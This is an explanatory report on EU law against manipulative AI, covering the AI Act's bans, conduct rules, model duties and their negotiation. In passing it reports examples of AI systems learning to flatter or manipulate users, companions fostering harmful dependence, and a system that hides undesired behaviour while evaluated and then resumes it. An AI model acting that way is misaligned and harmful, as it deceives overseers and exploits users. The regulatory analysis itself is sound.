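# Product bans and conduct rules for manipulative AI

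## What product bans and conduct rules are, and what counts as manipulation

Product bans and conduct rules are two legal tools that governments use against manipulation by artificial intelligence. A product ban forbids selling or using AI for a particular purpose or in a particular setting, however well the operator runs it. A conduct rule (or behavioral constraint) governs how a system or firm must behave, whatever the product is called. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains both, and older consumer law adds more conduct rules. Choosing between the tools has become harder because companies now build many products on one general-purpose model, and the same chat assistant may both draft letters and console its user.

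The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, sets requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency where the main risk is that people are misled, and leaves most other systems alone. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation, as well as emotion recognition in workplaces and education. Emotion recognition elsewhere counts as high-risk.

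### Models, systems and the firms behind them

The Act separates models from systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many downstream products. A general-purpose AI system is a product built on such a model that can itself serve a variety of purposes. The system adds features that shape a person's experience, such as a voice, a screen, instructions about tone, and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations. Manipulation can start in either the model or the system, since a model may have learned to flatter in training and a system may include an instruction to keep customers talking.

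The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Individuals who use one for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers.

Suppose that a software firm licenses a general-purpose model and builds a voice-and-camera assistant on it. The assistant hears a speaker's tone, sees the face and answers in a warm voice. An employer buys it as a coach for call-centre staff, a retailer uses it as a sales agent, and a lonely user subscribes at home and treats it as a friend. The model's maker is then the provider of a general-purpose model, and the software firm is the provider of a system. The employer and the retailer are deployers. The lonely user has no role at all in the Act's scheme, so in the home no deployer stands between the software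 firm and the person at risk, and whatever duty exists must fall on the companies further up the chain. (Roles can also coincide: a model maker that sells its own assistant provides both.)

### Sorting rules by what they name and whom they bind

These tools differ in what they target (an application, a technique or an outcome) and in whom they bind (the model maker, the system provider or the deployer). These differences distinguish them better than their headings do.

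| Rule | What it names | Whom it binds | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | An application in a setting | System providers and deployers | Product ban |
| AI Act ban on manipulation | Techniques, joined to an outcome | System providers and deployers | Largely a conduct rule |
| AI Act duties on general-purpose models | Documentation and, for the most capable models, an outcome (systemic risk) | Model makers | Conduct rule |
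| General clause of EU consumer law | Careless conduct, joined to an outcome | Traders who deal with consumers | Conduct rule |

The emotion-recognition ban is a product ban in the full sense, although it forbids only the use of the technology in certain settings. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data such as face or voice. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but this ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The same software could do both. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes more generally that the Act's list of prohibitions targets practices rather than technologies.

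The employer in the example could not avoid the emotion-recognition ban by making the assistant more accurate or by getting the staff's consent. The chapter *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) calls the ban's approach top-down, because legislators assessed the risk themselves instead of leaving others to assess it after the fact. An authority enforcing the ban does not need to show that any employee was harmed.

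That description fits the ban on manipulation much less well, because the provision names no application. It covers subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort a person's decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Somebody has to establish the distortion and the harm in each case. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells firms in *Prohibited practices* that all the Act's prohibitions require a case-by-case assessment. For manipulation, the assessment also covers how carefully the firm behaved. One of the European Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes users into excessive exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if the chatbot can distort users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and its provider has not taken appropriate preventive measures, even if the provider did not intend that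 result. The Commission would not apply the ban where manipulative behaviour is merely incidental and the provider has taken such measures.

A rule is a conduct rule, whatever its heading, if breaching it depends on the precautions taken. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the provision more strictly. But under the statutory wording, a breach already depends on effects and likely harm, so a stricter interpretation would not make the provision a ban on a kind of product.

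The boundary of the emotion-recognition ban is also unclear. The Act exempts only medical and safety uses, but the guidelines also allow an employer to use emotion recognition purely for personal training, provided that the results do not reach those responsible for personnel decisions and cannot affect assessment, promotion or the work relationship. Whether the staff coach in the example is lawful would therefore depend on where the employer sends the results, which is a question about conduct. The allowance is narrow, however, and prohibition remains the default.

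The duties on general-purpose models bind companies that the bans do not directly address. Article 2 of the Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists firms that market models separately from firms that market systems. The duties apply to a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, and the heaviest concern "systemic risk", meaning large-scale effects on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. Model makers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025. The bans refer to AI systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the guidelines also discuss general-purpose systems rather than models. If an assistant manipulates people because of how its underlying model was trained, the ban therefore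 falls on the software firm that supplies the assistant and on that firm's customers, all of whom may have little control over the training.

Consumer law takes the broadest approach. It uses a general clause, which is a broad prohibition that authorities apply case by case. The EU's general clause, in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, makes a commercial practice unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. The directive covers practices before, during and after a transaction between a business and a consumer, according to the European Commission's *Unfair commercial practices directive* page. It therefore covers the retailer's sales agent and the firm that sells the lonely user a subscription, but not the staff coach, because the employee is not buying anything.

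Some newer rules do not fit into a single row of the table. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, forbids AI systems intended to produce intimate images without consent. It also forbids systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. This second prohibition is a safeguard condition. It specifies an outcome, as a conduct rule would, but carries the consequence of a product ban.

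### Manipulation, persuasion, deception and coercion

In the sense relevant to these rules, manipulation is influence that works by impairing a person's ability to make an informed choice. The example of the retailer's assistant shows how it differs from related kinds of influence.

- Persuasion: the assistant explains that one washing machine uses less water than another and shows the figures.
- Deception: it claims that only one machine is left when the warehouse holds hundreds.
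- Coercion: it refuses to release an order that the customer has already paid for until she adds insurance. She understands her situation perfectly well but has no acceptable alternative.
- Manipulation: it hears anxiety in her voice and, without telling her, picks that moment to offer an expensive protection plan.

A rule against lying would not be enough, because every statement in the last case may be true. The categories also overlap. A false claim can be a means of manipulation, and the AI Act covers deceptive and manipulative techniques in the same prohibition. The Act does not treat coercion separately. The European Commission mentions it only briefly, as one of the things that can take influence beyond lawful persuasion, whereas the 2005 directive expressly covers it under aggressive commercial practices.

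Scholars often define manipulation more narrowly than the Act does. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (Kong, 2025) follows earlier literature in defining manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Its opposite is rational persuasion, which works through reason, evidence and sound argument. Both concepts are hard to apply when the influencer is a machine.

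A definition of manipulation that requires human intent would miss some manipulative AI systems. A system can learn to manipulate from examples in its training data, or from training that rewards answers people rate highly, without any engineer wanting it to. The European Commission therefore reads the Act's ban as covering systems that manipulate "without any human intending them to do so", even though the provision uses the word "purposefully". This reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, but it seems necessary if the ban is to cover learned behaviour at all.

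The Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation mainly by how open the system is. A system that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, to serve them better, is persuading them, while one that secretly reads their emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy is manipulating them. Persuasion in this account may appeal to emotions as well as to reason, so a warm voice or a touching story is not suspect in itself. Even subliminal techniques can be acceptable, as in a language course whose learners know about them and freely agree to them.

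The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, also cover techniques that people notice but still cannot resist. The lonely user may know that the friend is software and that the company profits from long conversations, and still stay up talking until three. Disclosure would therefore resolve this case less readily than the retailer's.

The Act also does not ban everything that counts as manipulation. Much the same technique can be allowed or banned, depending on its consequences. According to the guidelines, the ban does not apply to a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because it is not likely to cause significant harm. A companion with a human-like design that makes users more engaged also stays outside the ban, as long as it is not reasonably likely to produce serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The guidelines' examples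 of psychological harm include a companion that fosters emotional dependence and may lead to suicidal behaviour.

### Five yardsticks for comparing the tools

Evidence about these rules ranges from court decisions to laboratory experiments, so comparing the rules requires common measures. Five useful measures are which harms a rule covers, how easy it is to prove a breach, how easy it is to avoid the rule, which harmless uses it prevents, and how quickly authorities can update it.

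The emotion-recognition ban protects the call-centre worker but not the lonely user. The manipulation ban protects both, but only from significant harm. If the retailer's assistant talked thousands of people into a needless ten-euro plan, the European Commission would consider the number of people affected when judging significance. But it also requires that the effects on individuals be material and significant in each case, and a loss of ten euros probably is not. Consumer law has no such threshold and seems better suited to this case, but it protects economic decisions and would not cover many of the harms a companion could cause.

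A breach of a product ban is easier to prove than a breach of a conduct rule. For the ban on emotion recognition at work, an authority has to show that the system infers emotions from biometric data and that someone uses it in a workplace. For manipulation, it must connect a technique to a distorted decision and that decision to harm, even though the conversations may differ for every user. The Commission asks only for a plausible causal link, but acknowledges that psychological harm can build up slowly and is hard to measure.

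Product bans and conduct rules can be avoided in different ways. The guidelines warn employers that they cannot escape the emotion-recognition ban by relabelling an emotion as an "attitude". But inferring emotions from written text does not involve biometric data, so an employer could leave the ban's scope by switching the coach from voices to typed messages. A conduct rule applies whatever the input, but it depends on someone observing the conduct, which a system may hide. The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards.

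The emotion-recognition ban also blocks some harmless uses that workers might have wanted. It covers tools that detect burnout or depression at work, because the Commission reads the medical exception narrowly and excludes general monitoring of well-being from it. It is hard to know how many good tools the ban keeps off the market, since nobody builds them. A conduct rule leaves the careful version of such a tool legal, at least on paper, but firms that are unsure what counts as careful may still hold back.

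Adding a practice to the AI Act's list takes legislation by the Parliament and the Council, as the 2026 amendment did. The Commission can revise its guidelines on its own, but it cannot use them to create a new prohibition. The general clause of 2005 applies to sales chatbots without amendment because it describes an effect on consumers rather than a particular technology.

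## What legal and economic theory predicts about the two tools

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is set before anyone acts. A court or agency decides the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, when it later judges what somebody did. By this definition, the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work is a rule, and the general clause of EU consumer law is a standard. Most conduct rules are also standards, despite their name, although a legislature can write a precise one, for instance by requiring chatbots to identify themselves as software.

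Rules typically cost more to write than standards because the lawmaker has to investigate the conduct and decide in advance what the law requires. Standards cost more to use because each firm has to work out what the law demands and each adjudicator has to decide afresh. If a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard and saves *d* each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper overall after more than *F*/*d* applications. For example, if the extra research and drafting cost two million euros and each application saved 5,000 euros, the rule would recover its extra cost after 400 applications. Rules therefore suit frequent conduct, provided it is fairly uniform. If it varies widely, the lawmaker must study many variants beforehand, including some that never occur.

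Kaplow also argues that firms are more likely to act on the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires, so a rule tends to guide them better than a standard whose meaning emerges only later. A call centre needs little legal advice to learn that it may not track its employees' anger, but the maker of a companion chatbot will find it much harder to learn how warm the chatbot may be.

A general-purpose assistant may hold millions of conversations, which favours a rule, but the conversations differ, which favours a standard. Some tricks recur in nearly the same form, such as the false claim that only one washing machine is left. Kaplow's reasoning supports precise rules against those tricks in any product, and gives less support to rules based on product categories.

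Standards also shift work to the firms. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out that under principle-based regulation, companies interpret the principles and decide how best to comply. They often know their systems better than any official does, but they also have a reason to choose the interpretation that suits them.

### Over- and under-inclusion

A law is over-inclusive if it forbids harmless conduct and under-inclusive if it misses harmful conduct. The emotion-recognition ban is both, because it blocks burnout detectors but misses an AI coach that reads typed text. Kaplow treats this as a question of how detailed a law is, separate from the question of timing. A legislature can make a ban more accurate by adding exceptions, but this makes the law harder to draft and apply. An agency can also apply a vague standard crudely.

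Firms can make under-inclusion worse by redesigning their products. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give an example from European law on genetically modified crops. The law targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which carry comparable or possibly greater risks. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such products "perverse innovations". An essay on the website of NCRC, a US coalition for fair lending, similarly argues that a ban on facial recognition achieves nothing if companies identify people by their phones instead.

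Product categories worked better when developers built each system for one task. The maker and buyer of a hiring tool, for example, could both foresee most of what might go wrong. A general-purpose system may have some uses that fall within a banned category and others that do not.

### Regulating uses or regulating models

A related debate is about where the law should intervene in the chain from model to user. A product ban always specifies a use, while a conduct rule can apply at any point in the chain.

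a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* argues for regulating uses by comparing AI to a hammer: the law punishes a person who attacks someone with one and leaves the manufacture of hammers alone. (a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so it has money at stake.) The programmer Jeremy Howard, in a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, adds that if the law made the creators of general-purpose tools liable, only big companies with large legal teams could build them.

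Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. One model may be used for hiring, children's stories and legal drafting, but these uses have no harm in common. A law aimed at the model itself can therefore target little except technical properties, such as the computing power used in training. A computing threshold could miss a cheap misinformation bot and cover a climate simulation. Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers only where laws about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harm.

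Supporters of model-level regulation reply that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that regulating such a model use by use is a "losing game of whac-a-mole", at least for the more extreme risks (openparliament.ca). Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that governments regulate the design of planes as well as their use.

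*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the most telling argument about manipulation. A tendency to deceive may arise in training, and users, who may also be its victims, can rarely detect or correct it. A rule that relies on users to behave responsibly therefore does not protect a subscriber whose AI companion manipulates him.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to model-level triggers. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below that threshold but outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics. They would instead regulate large developers as firms, for example those that spend over a billion dollars a year on AI research and development. Their proposal concerns the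 novel risks of the most advanced AI. It would cover the company that trained the companion's model, but probably not a small firm that licenses the model and instructs it to keep subscribers talking.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that duties on model makers alone risk giving a "free pass" to firms that build harmful applications, while enforcement against application developers alone might miss the companies with the most influence over the technology. After a compromise on general-purpose models, the AI Act places duties on both groups. This requires a clear line between model and system, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) predicts misallocated obligations, duplicated work and enforcement gaps wherever the line is ambiguous.

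### The case for bans and the replies

The AI Now Institute's *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* says that bans show that decisions about the use of AI belong to the public. Emotion detection is first on the institute's list of targets. A ban sends that message clearly as long as emotion detection is a separate product. But an assistant may notice that its user sounds upset as part of ordinary conversation, and a ban broad enough to cover that would also cover much of what makes the assistant useful.

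Bans also spare authorities from proving that a particular person suffered harm. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* notes that the US product safety regulator banned lawn darts in 1988 after just a few deaths, and argues that waiting for more would have been a dereliction of duty. But a conduct rule can also do without such proof. Under the duty of loyalty that Hartzog, Richards and colleagues (2025) propose in *Against AI Half Measures*, an authority would have to prove that a company exploited a trusting user for its own gain, but not that any other tangible harm followed.

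The argument from weak consent seems stronger. Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, argue that consent cannot justify facial surveillance, because individuals cannot see the risks and their consent does not capture everyone else's interests. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, replies that a ban on private face recognition would also stop people from using it to unlock their own phones, and prefers strict opt-in consent. Hartzog, in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, answers that even benign uses accustom people to the technology and so make worse uses easier to introduce. This prediction is hard to test because it concerns decades of social change. But opt-in consent is weakest as a safeguard when an employer asks for it, because an employee who refuses may lose their job. The case for a ban is therefore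 stronger for the workplace than for the home.

### The case for conduct rules and the replies

A conduct rule can cover a use that nobody foresaw. Hartzog and colleagues, who also want to prohibit emotion recognition outright, point to American consumer protection, whose broad standards date from 1914 and have since covered privacy policies and weak data security. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes flexible rules as strong candidates because the uses of machine learning vary so much.

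A rule that covers manipulative conduct does little if nobody observes the conduct. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) agrees that a single prescriptive rule cannot fit AI with many functions, but expects performance standards and after-the-fact liability to work poorly too, because they are hard to monitor and enforce. It recommends management-based regulation, which pushes developers and users to manage their own risks in advance. Hartzog and colleagues are wary of relying on such procedures because companies have often reduced them to box-checking. The disagreement is about whether a regulator can distinguish a serious internal process from one that exists only for show.

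Conduct rules should also block fewer harmless uses than product bans. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules on use write today's assumptions into law and may forbid good ideas that nobody has had yet. A conduct rule avoids this only if careful firms can tell what it forbids. In *Epilogue*, Sunstein (2025) argues that the law should act only in the most egregious cases of manipulation, and he writes in The Guardian that a moral right against manipulation can be broad but a legal right should be narrow. A narrow legal right protects honest sellers but also permits milder tricks, such as selling anxious customers a protection plan they do not need.

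Legislators can combine the tools. Hartzog and colleagues recommend a general duty as a backstop, with specific and sometimes restrictive rules for the contexts most open to abuse.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison. Companies deploy one general-purpose model in 1,000 ways, of which 150 are harmful and 850 harmless. A banned category contains 60 of the harmful deployments and 40 of the harmless ones. A conduct rule covers all 1,000, but authorities catch only 30% of the harmful deployments and wrongly act against 2% of the harmless ones.

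| Policy | Harmful deployments stopped | Harmless deployments lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fully obeyed ban | 60 (40%) | 40 |
| Conduct rule | 45 (30%) | 17 |
| Both together | 87 (58%) | about 56 |
| Ban after harmful uses spread | 20 (13%) | 40 |

At first the ban stops 15 more harmful deployments than the conduct rule, but it also blocks 23 more harmless ones. The ban is the better choice if stopping one harmful deployment is worth losing more than about one and a half harmless ones. Harmful uses then spread to products outside the banned category, leaving only 20 of the 150 inside it. The ban now stops 13% of the harm, even though everyone obeys it, while the conduct rule still stops 30%.

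The general condition is simple. Let *H* be the number of harmful deployments, *s* the share of them inside the banned category, *c* the share of those that the ban actually stops (compliance), and *r* the catch rate of the conduct rule. The ban stops *s* × *c* × *H* deployments and the conduct rule stops *r* × *H*. The conduct rule therefore stops more whenever

*r* > *s* × *c*.

In the initial case, *s* is 0.4, so the two tools perform equally well if compliance with the ban falls to 75%. After the spread, the conduct rule needs a catch rate of just over 13% to outperform a perfectly obeyed ban.

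The condition leaves out harmless deployments, which matter more as a model is put to more uses. If the total grew to 10,000 deployments, with 150 still harmful, a 2% error rate would wrongly affect 197 harmless deployments to stop 45 harmful ones. A conduct rule for a very widely used model therefore needs an error rate much lower than the 2% used here.

### Changing the assumptions

The example counts every harmful deployment equally, but legislators presumably choose categories where they expect the worst harm. If each of the 20 harmful deployments left in the category did five times as much damage as one outside it, the ban would stop 43% of the total damage, against 30% for the conduct rule. The two tools would stop equal shares if the ratio were about 2.8. Authorities can also aim a conduct rule at the gravest cases, which would raise the share of damage it stops. Some harms can't be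 weighted this way. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that certain AI technologies create deep uncertainties, for which nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact.

The example also leaves out deterrence. If fear of being caught led one in five of the 105 uncaught harmful deployers to reform, the conduct rule would stop 66 harmful deployments, more than the original ban. But if fear also led 5% of the harmless deployers whom the authorities had left alone to withdraw, society would lose about 59 harmless uses instead of 17. Kaplow's point about the cost of learning the law suggests that clear guidance would deter more harmful uses and fewer harmless ones. Under a ban, an employer can comply by replacing a voice-based coach with an equally intrusive text-based one, so a high compliance rate may conceal harm that continues through other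 products.

The most doubtful assumption is that the catch rate stays at 30% while uses multiply. Wang and colleagues explain why it may fall. An evaluator of a single-task system knows what to measure, which inputs to expect and how to repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no defined task, and its behaviour changes with the instructions and adaptations that each product adds. Nor will an authority's staff grow automatically with the number of products. Suppose that new uses outside the banned category triple the harmful deployments to 450, while the authority can still handle only 45 cases. The category's share of the harm falls to 13% and the catch rate to 10%, so the ban still leads by 60 deployments to 45. A ban thus loses its lead when harm moves out of its category, but it can keep that lead when new harm appears elsewhere, unless enforcement of the conduct rule grows too.

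Enforcement could keep pace with harmful deployments if many of them had a common cause. For example, if a model has learned in training to exploit anxious users, one order against its maker might correct hundreds of products at once. But the authority has to find sellers one by one when each has written its own manipulative instructions.

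## How the AI Act's bans and model duties were negotiated, 2021 to 2024

EU legislators had to choose between these tools while the technology was changing quickly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for the three institutions then reached a deal in December 2023 in closed talks known as trilogues. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed in May.

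Each institution published its opening position, so most phrases in the Act are easy to trace to their origin. The last round is harder to follow because the negotiators met in private and outsiders relied partly on leaked papers. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) set the three positions side by side during the talks and added possible compromises, which an AI program had generated from the other texts. The law firm Schoenherr circulated a draft agreement dated 21 January 2024, six weeks after the deal (*AI-Act Draft*, 2024). We therefore know who won each point, but can often only guess why the other side gave way.

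Bans were controversial even before 2021. Some members of the Commission's expert advisory group on AI later said that industry pressure had made the group drop the term "red lines" from its policy recommendations. A leaked draft of the Commission's 2020 White Paper contained a moratorium on facial recognition, which the published version omitted.

### From subliminal techniques to manipulation

The Commission's early draft on manipulation was broader than its eventual proposal. *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021) reproduces a text that spread on social media before the official publication. According to its recitals, the law would prohibit manipulative AI practices that lead people to actions, opinions or choices "to their detriment" that they would otherwise have avoided, and any detriment, including financial detriment, would count. The recitals mentioned misleading user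 interfaces that adapt automatically, a form of dark pattern (a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make). They also included a wide exception allowing public authorities to use such practices to safeguard public security, subject to safeguards for other people's rights.

The official proposal dropped that exception for manipulation, but it covered far less. It banned AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort someone's behaviour, and only if physical or psychological harm was likely. Another provision banned systems that exploit a specific group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, gave the example of a talking toy that lures a child into danger, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021).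 Because a child can hear the toy, her example fits the provision on vulnerable groups better than the one on subliminal techniques. The example also involves a product with one purpose, an obvious victim and a physical injury.

The general-purpose assistant in the earlier example would have fallen outside both provisions in most of its roles. As a sales agent, it speaks audibly and the customer loses only money, whereas the provisions required physical or psychological harm. As a companion, it might cause psychological harm, but a warm voice is not a subliminal technique, and the provision on vulnerable groups covered age and disability, not loneliness.

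Critics noticed the gap quickly. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, found in *AIA in-depth #2* that the ban was "limited to a very rare and narrow set of practices". Access Now, a digital-rights group, listed the shortcomings of the first prohibitions in its *Submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) and asked for criteria for adding new ones. The Future of Life Institute (2022), in a paper on manipulation and the draft Act, cited press reports on Instagram's effects on teenage girls and on Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data for political targeting. People can see the posts and advertisements in both cases, so a ban on imperceptible stimuli would hardly cover either.

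Legal scholars soon pointed out a separate weakness in the words "in order to". The Commission's recitals described the banned systems as "intended to distort human behaviour". A company could answer that it had only set its system to increase sales or keep users interested, and that the system had found the manipulative method by itself.

In the Council's text, the national governments fixed this weakness by covering systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, but they left the other weakness, the requirement that a system use subliminal techniques. They also required harm to be "reasonably likely" instead of merely likely, and extended the companion provision to people in a specific social or economic situation. García Majado notes in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* that the Council adjusted the bans already on the list but added none.

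Governments were also trying to limit the Act's burden on business. In a press release on the agreement, *Council of EU* (2022), the Council presented its position as a "delicate balance" that would boost innovation and the uptake of AI. *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) reports that the Council narrowed the definition of an AI system to software developed through machine learning or through logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The narrower definition also affected the bans, which apply only to AI systems. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) praised the Council's work on the definition and on high-risk systems, but remained "gravely troubled" by the overall direction of the Act.

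The European Parliament (2023) adopted amendments that extended the ban beyond subliminal techniques to include "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and rewrote most of the remaining conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum also attributes the broader list of techniques to Parliament. The table compares the Commission's wording with the final law.

| Element | Commission, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 | Who proposed the change |
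|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | "subliminal techniques" | also "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Parliament |
| Aim or effect | "in order to materially distort" | "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" | Council, then Parliament |
| People affected | "a person's behaviour" | "a person or a group of persons" | Parliament |
| Effect on choice | no separate condition | "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | Parliament |
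| Harm | "physical or psychological harm" | "significant harm" | Parliament |
| Likelihood | "likely to cause" | "reasonably likely to cause" | Council |

Much of Parliament's wording for the first ban on the Act's list comes from an existing conduct rule in consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 defines material distortion as appreciably impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that the consumer takes a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. Parliament used almost the same formula, but left out the word "transactional" and added a threshold of harm.

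Some of the changes narrowed the ban. "Significant harm" covers financial loss, which the Commission's text had left out, but it excludes minor harm. An authority must also prove that the person's choice was impaired and their decision altered. Members of Parliament put these conditions into their own text, so the governments did not extract them as concessions in the closed talks. Parliament also stated in a recital that lawful commercial practices, for example in advertising, should not in themselves violate the ban, and the final Act kept a similar statement.

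Other parts of Parliament's recital made the ban more useful against software that people talk to for months, by covering harm that accumulated over time and harm that neither the provider nor the deployer intended. But Parliament did not presume an intention to distort behaviour where the distortion came from outside factors that the firm could not reasonably foresee and mitigate. A firm's foresight and precautions were therefore relevant to the ban even at the drafting stage.

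Parliament wanted the companion provision to cover the exploitation of a person's "known or predicted personality traits", but failed to get this. The final provision covers people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. If an assistant works out from conversation that a user is impulsive or afraid of being alone, and uses that against him, only the general manipulation ban can apply, unless he also belongs to one of the protected groups. The omission matters for AI in particular because software can infer such traits more easily, and for more people, than any salesman could.

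### Emotion recognition: from disclosure to a partial ban

The Commission did not propose to ban emotion recognition in any setting, but it would have required companies and authorities that used it to tell the people exposed to it. It placed this duty among the rules on risks of manipulation, and reasoned that people who knew about a system could make an informed choice or step back. This is plausible for shoppers, who can leave the store, but not for employees who have to wear a headset that measures their mood.

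The proposal classed some emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which brought stricter requirements on data, testing and human oversight. It explicitly listed these systems, alongside lie detectors, when used by police or border authorities. A system that read emotions at work or in education could also be high-risk if its purpose was to evaluate staff or students.

Many organisations thought this too weak. Access Now criticised the Commission's definition of emotion recognition as inadequate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* recommended adding emotion recognition to the list of prohibited practices. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which advise on and coordinate privacy law in the EU, wanted a general ban with exceptions for uses such as health care. García Majado also credits pressure from the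 Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, and mentions a joint statement that 123 civil-society organisations signed in 2021.

The Council kept to disclosure for emotion recognition, while Parliament chose to ban it, but only in policing, border management, workplaces and education. In the recital explaining the ban, members of Parliament questioned the technology's scientific basis, a concern that had little to do with manipulation. They argued that the same emotion does not reliably produce the same facial movement or change of pulse, that a given movement does not correspond to exactly one emotion, and that context and culture affect both. They concluded that abuse was especially likely in the four settings.

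The closed talks halved the list.

| Setting | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | High-risk | Ban | High-risk |
| Border control | High-risk | Ban | High-risk |
| Workplaces | Disclosure; high-risk if used to evaluate staff | Ban | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Education | Disclosure; high-risk if used to assess students | Ban | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons |
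| Elsewhere, such as shops | Disclosure | High-risk | High-risk, with disclosure |

The Commission had singled out emotion recognition by police and border authorities for strict control, but the final law does not ban it in either setting. García Majado finds this hard to justify, because a technology too unreliable for offices and schools is also unreliable at a border crossing. The final recital gives a second reason for the ban, the imbalance of power between the person and the institution, but she points out that this imbalance is even greater in migration and policing.

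Bargaining explains the outcome better than either reason. Parliament had also proposed a broad ban on software that predicts crime and a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. The final law prohibits predicting whether individuals will commit crimes only when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits, and it restricts live facial recognition only in law enforcement, with exceptions. García Majado links the narrower ban on crime prediction to the interests of member states whose police already used such tools. The same interests probably kept emotion recognition at borders and in police stations out of the ban, although the public documents do not prove it. Governments did accept some restrictions on themselves, since the ban on emotion recognition also covers public employers and state schools.

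Parliament's amendment did not include the exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The data protection bodies had wanted a health exception to a general ban, but in the final law a similar exception applies to a ban that already covers only two settings. The exceptions also make the ban depend again on a system's intended purpose, which is awkward when an employer might use the same assistant to detect exhaustion and to judge performance.

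### General-purpose models: from silence to two tiers

The Commission's proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. It followed product-safety law, in which a product's intended purpose determines what its maker must do. The leaked early draft had said that the law should focus on the concrete use of AI systems and not on the technology itself, but it also said that nobody could anticipate all possible uses. Rules based on intended purpose work badly for a model whose purposes are still unknown when its maker sells it, and this problem caused most of the later dispute.

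The Council first addressed general-purpose AI systems in its first compromise text, from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Under that text, selling such a system would not by itself have brought a company under the Act. A firm that later gave the system a regulated purpose would have taken on the duties. The French government, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, proposed duties for the original makers instead.

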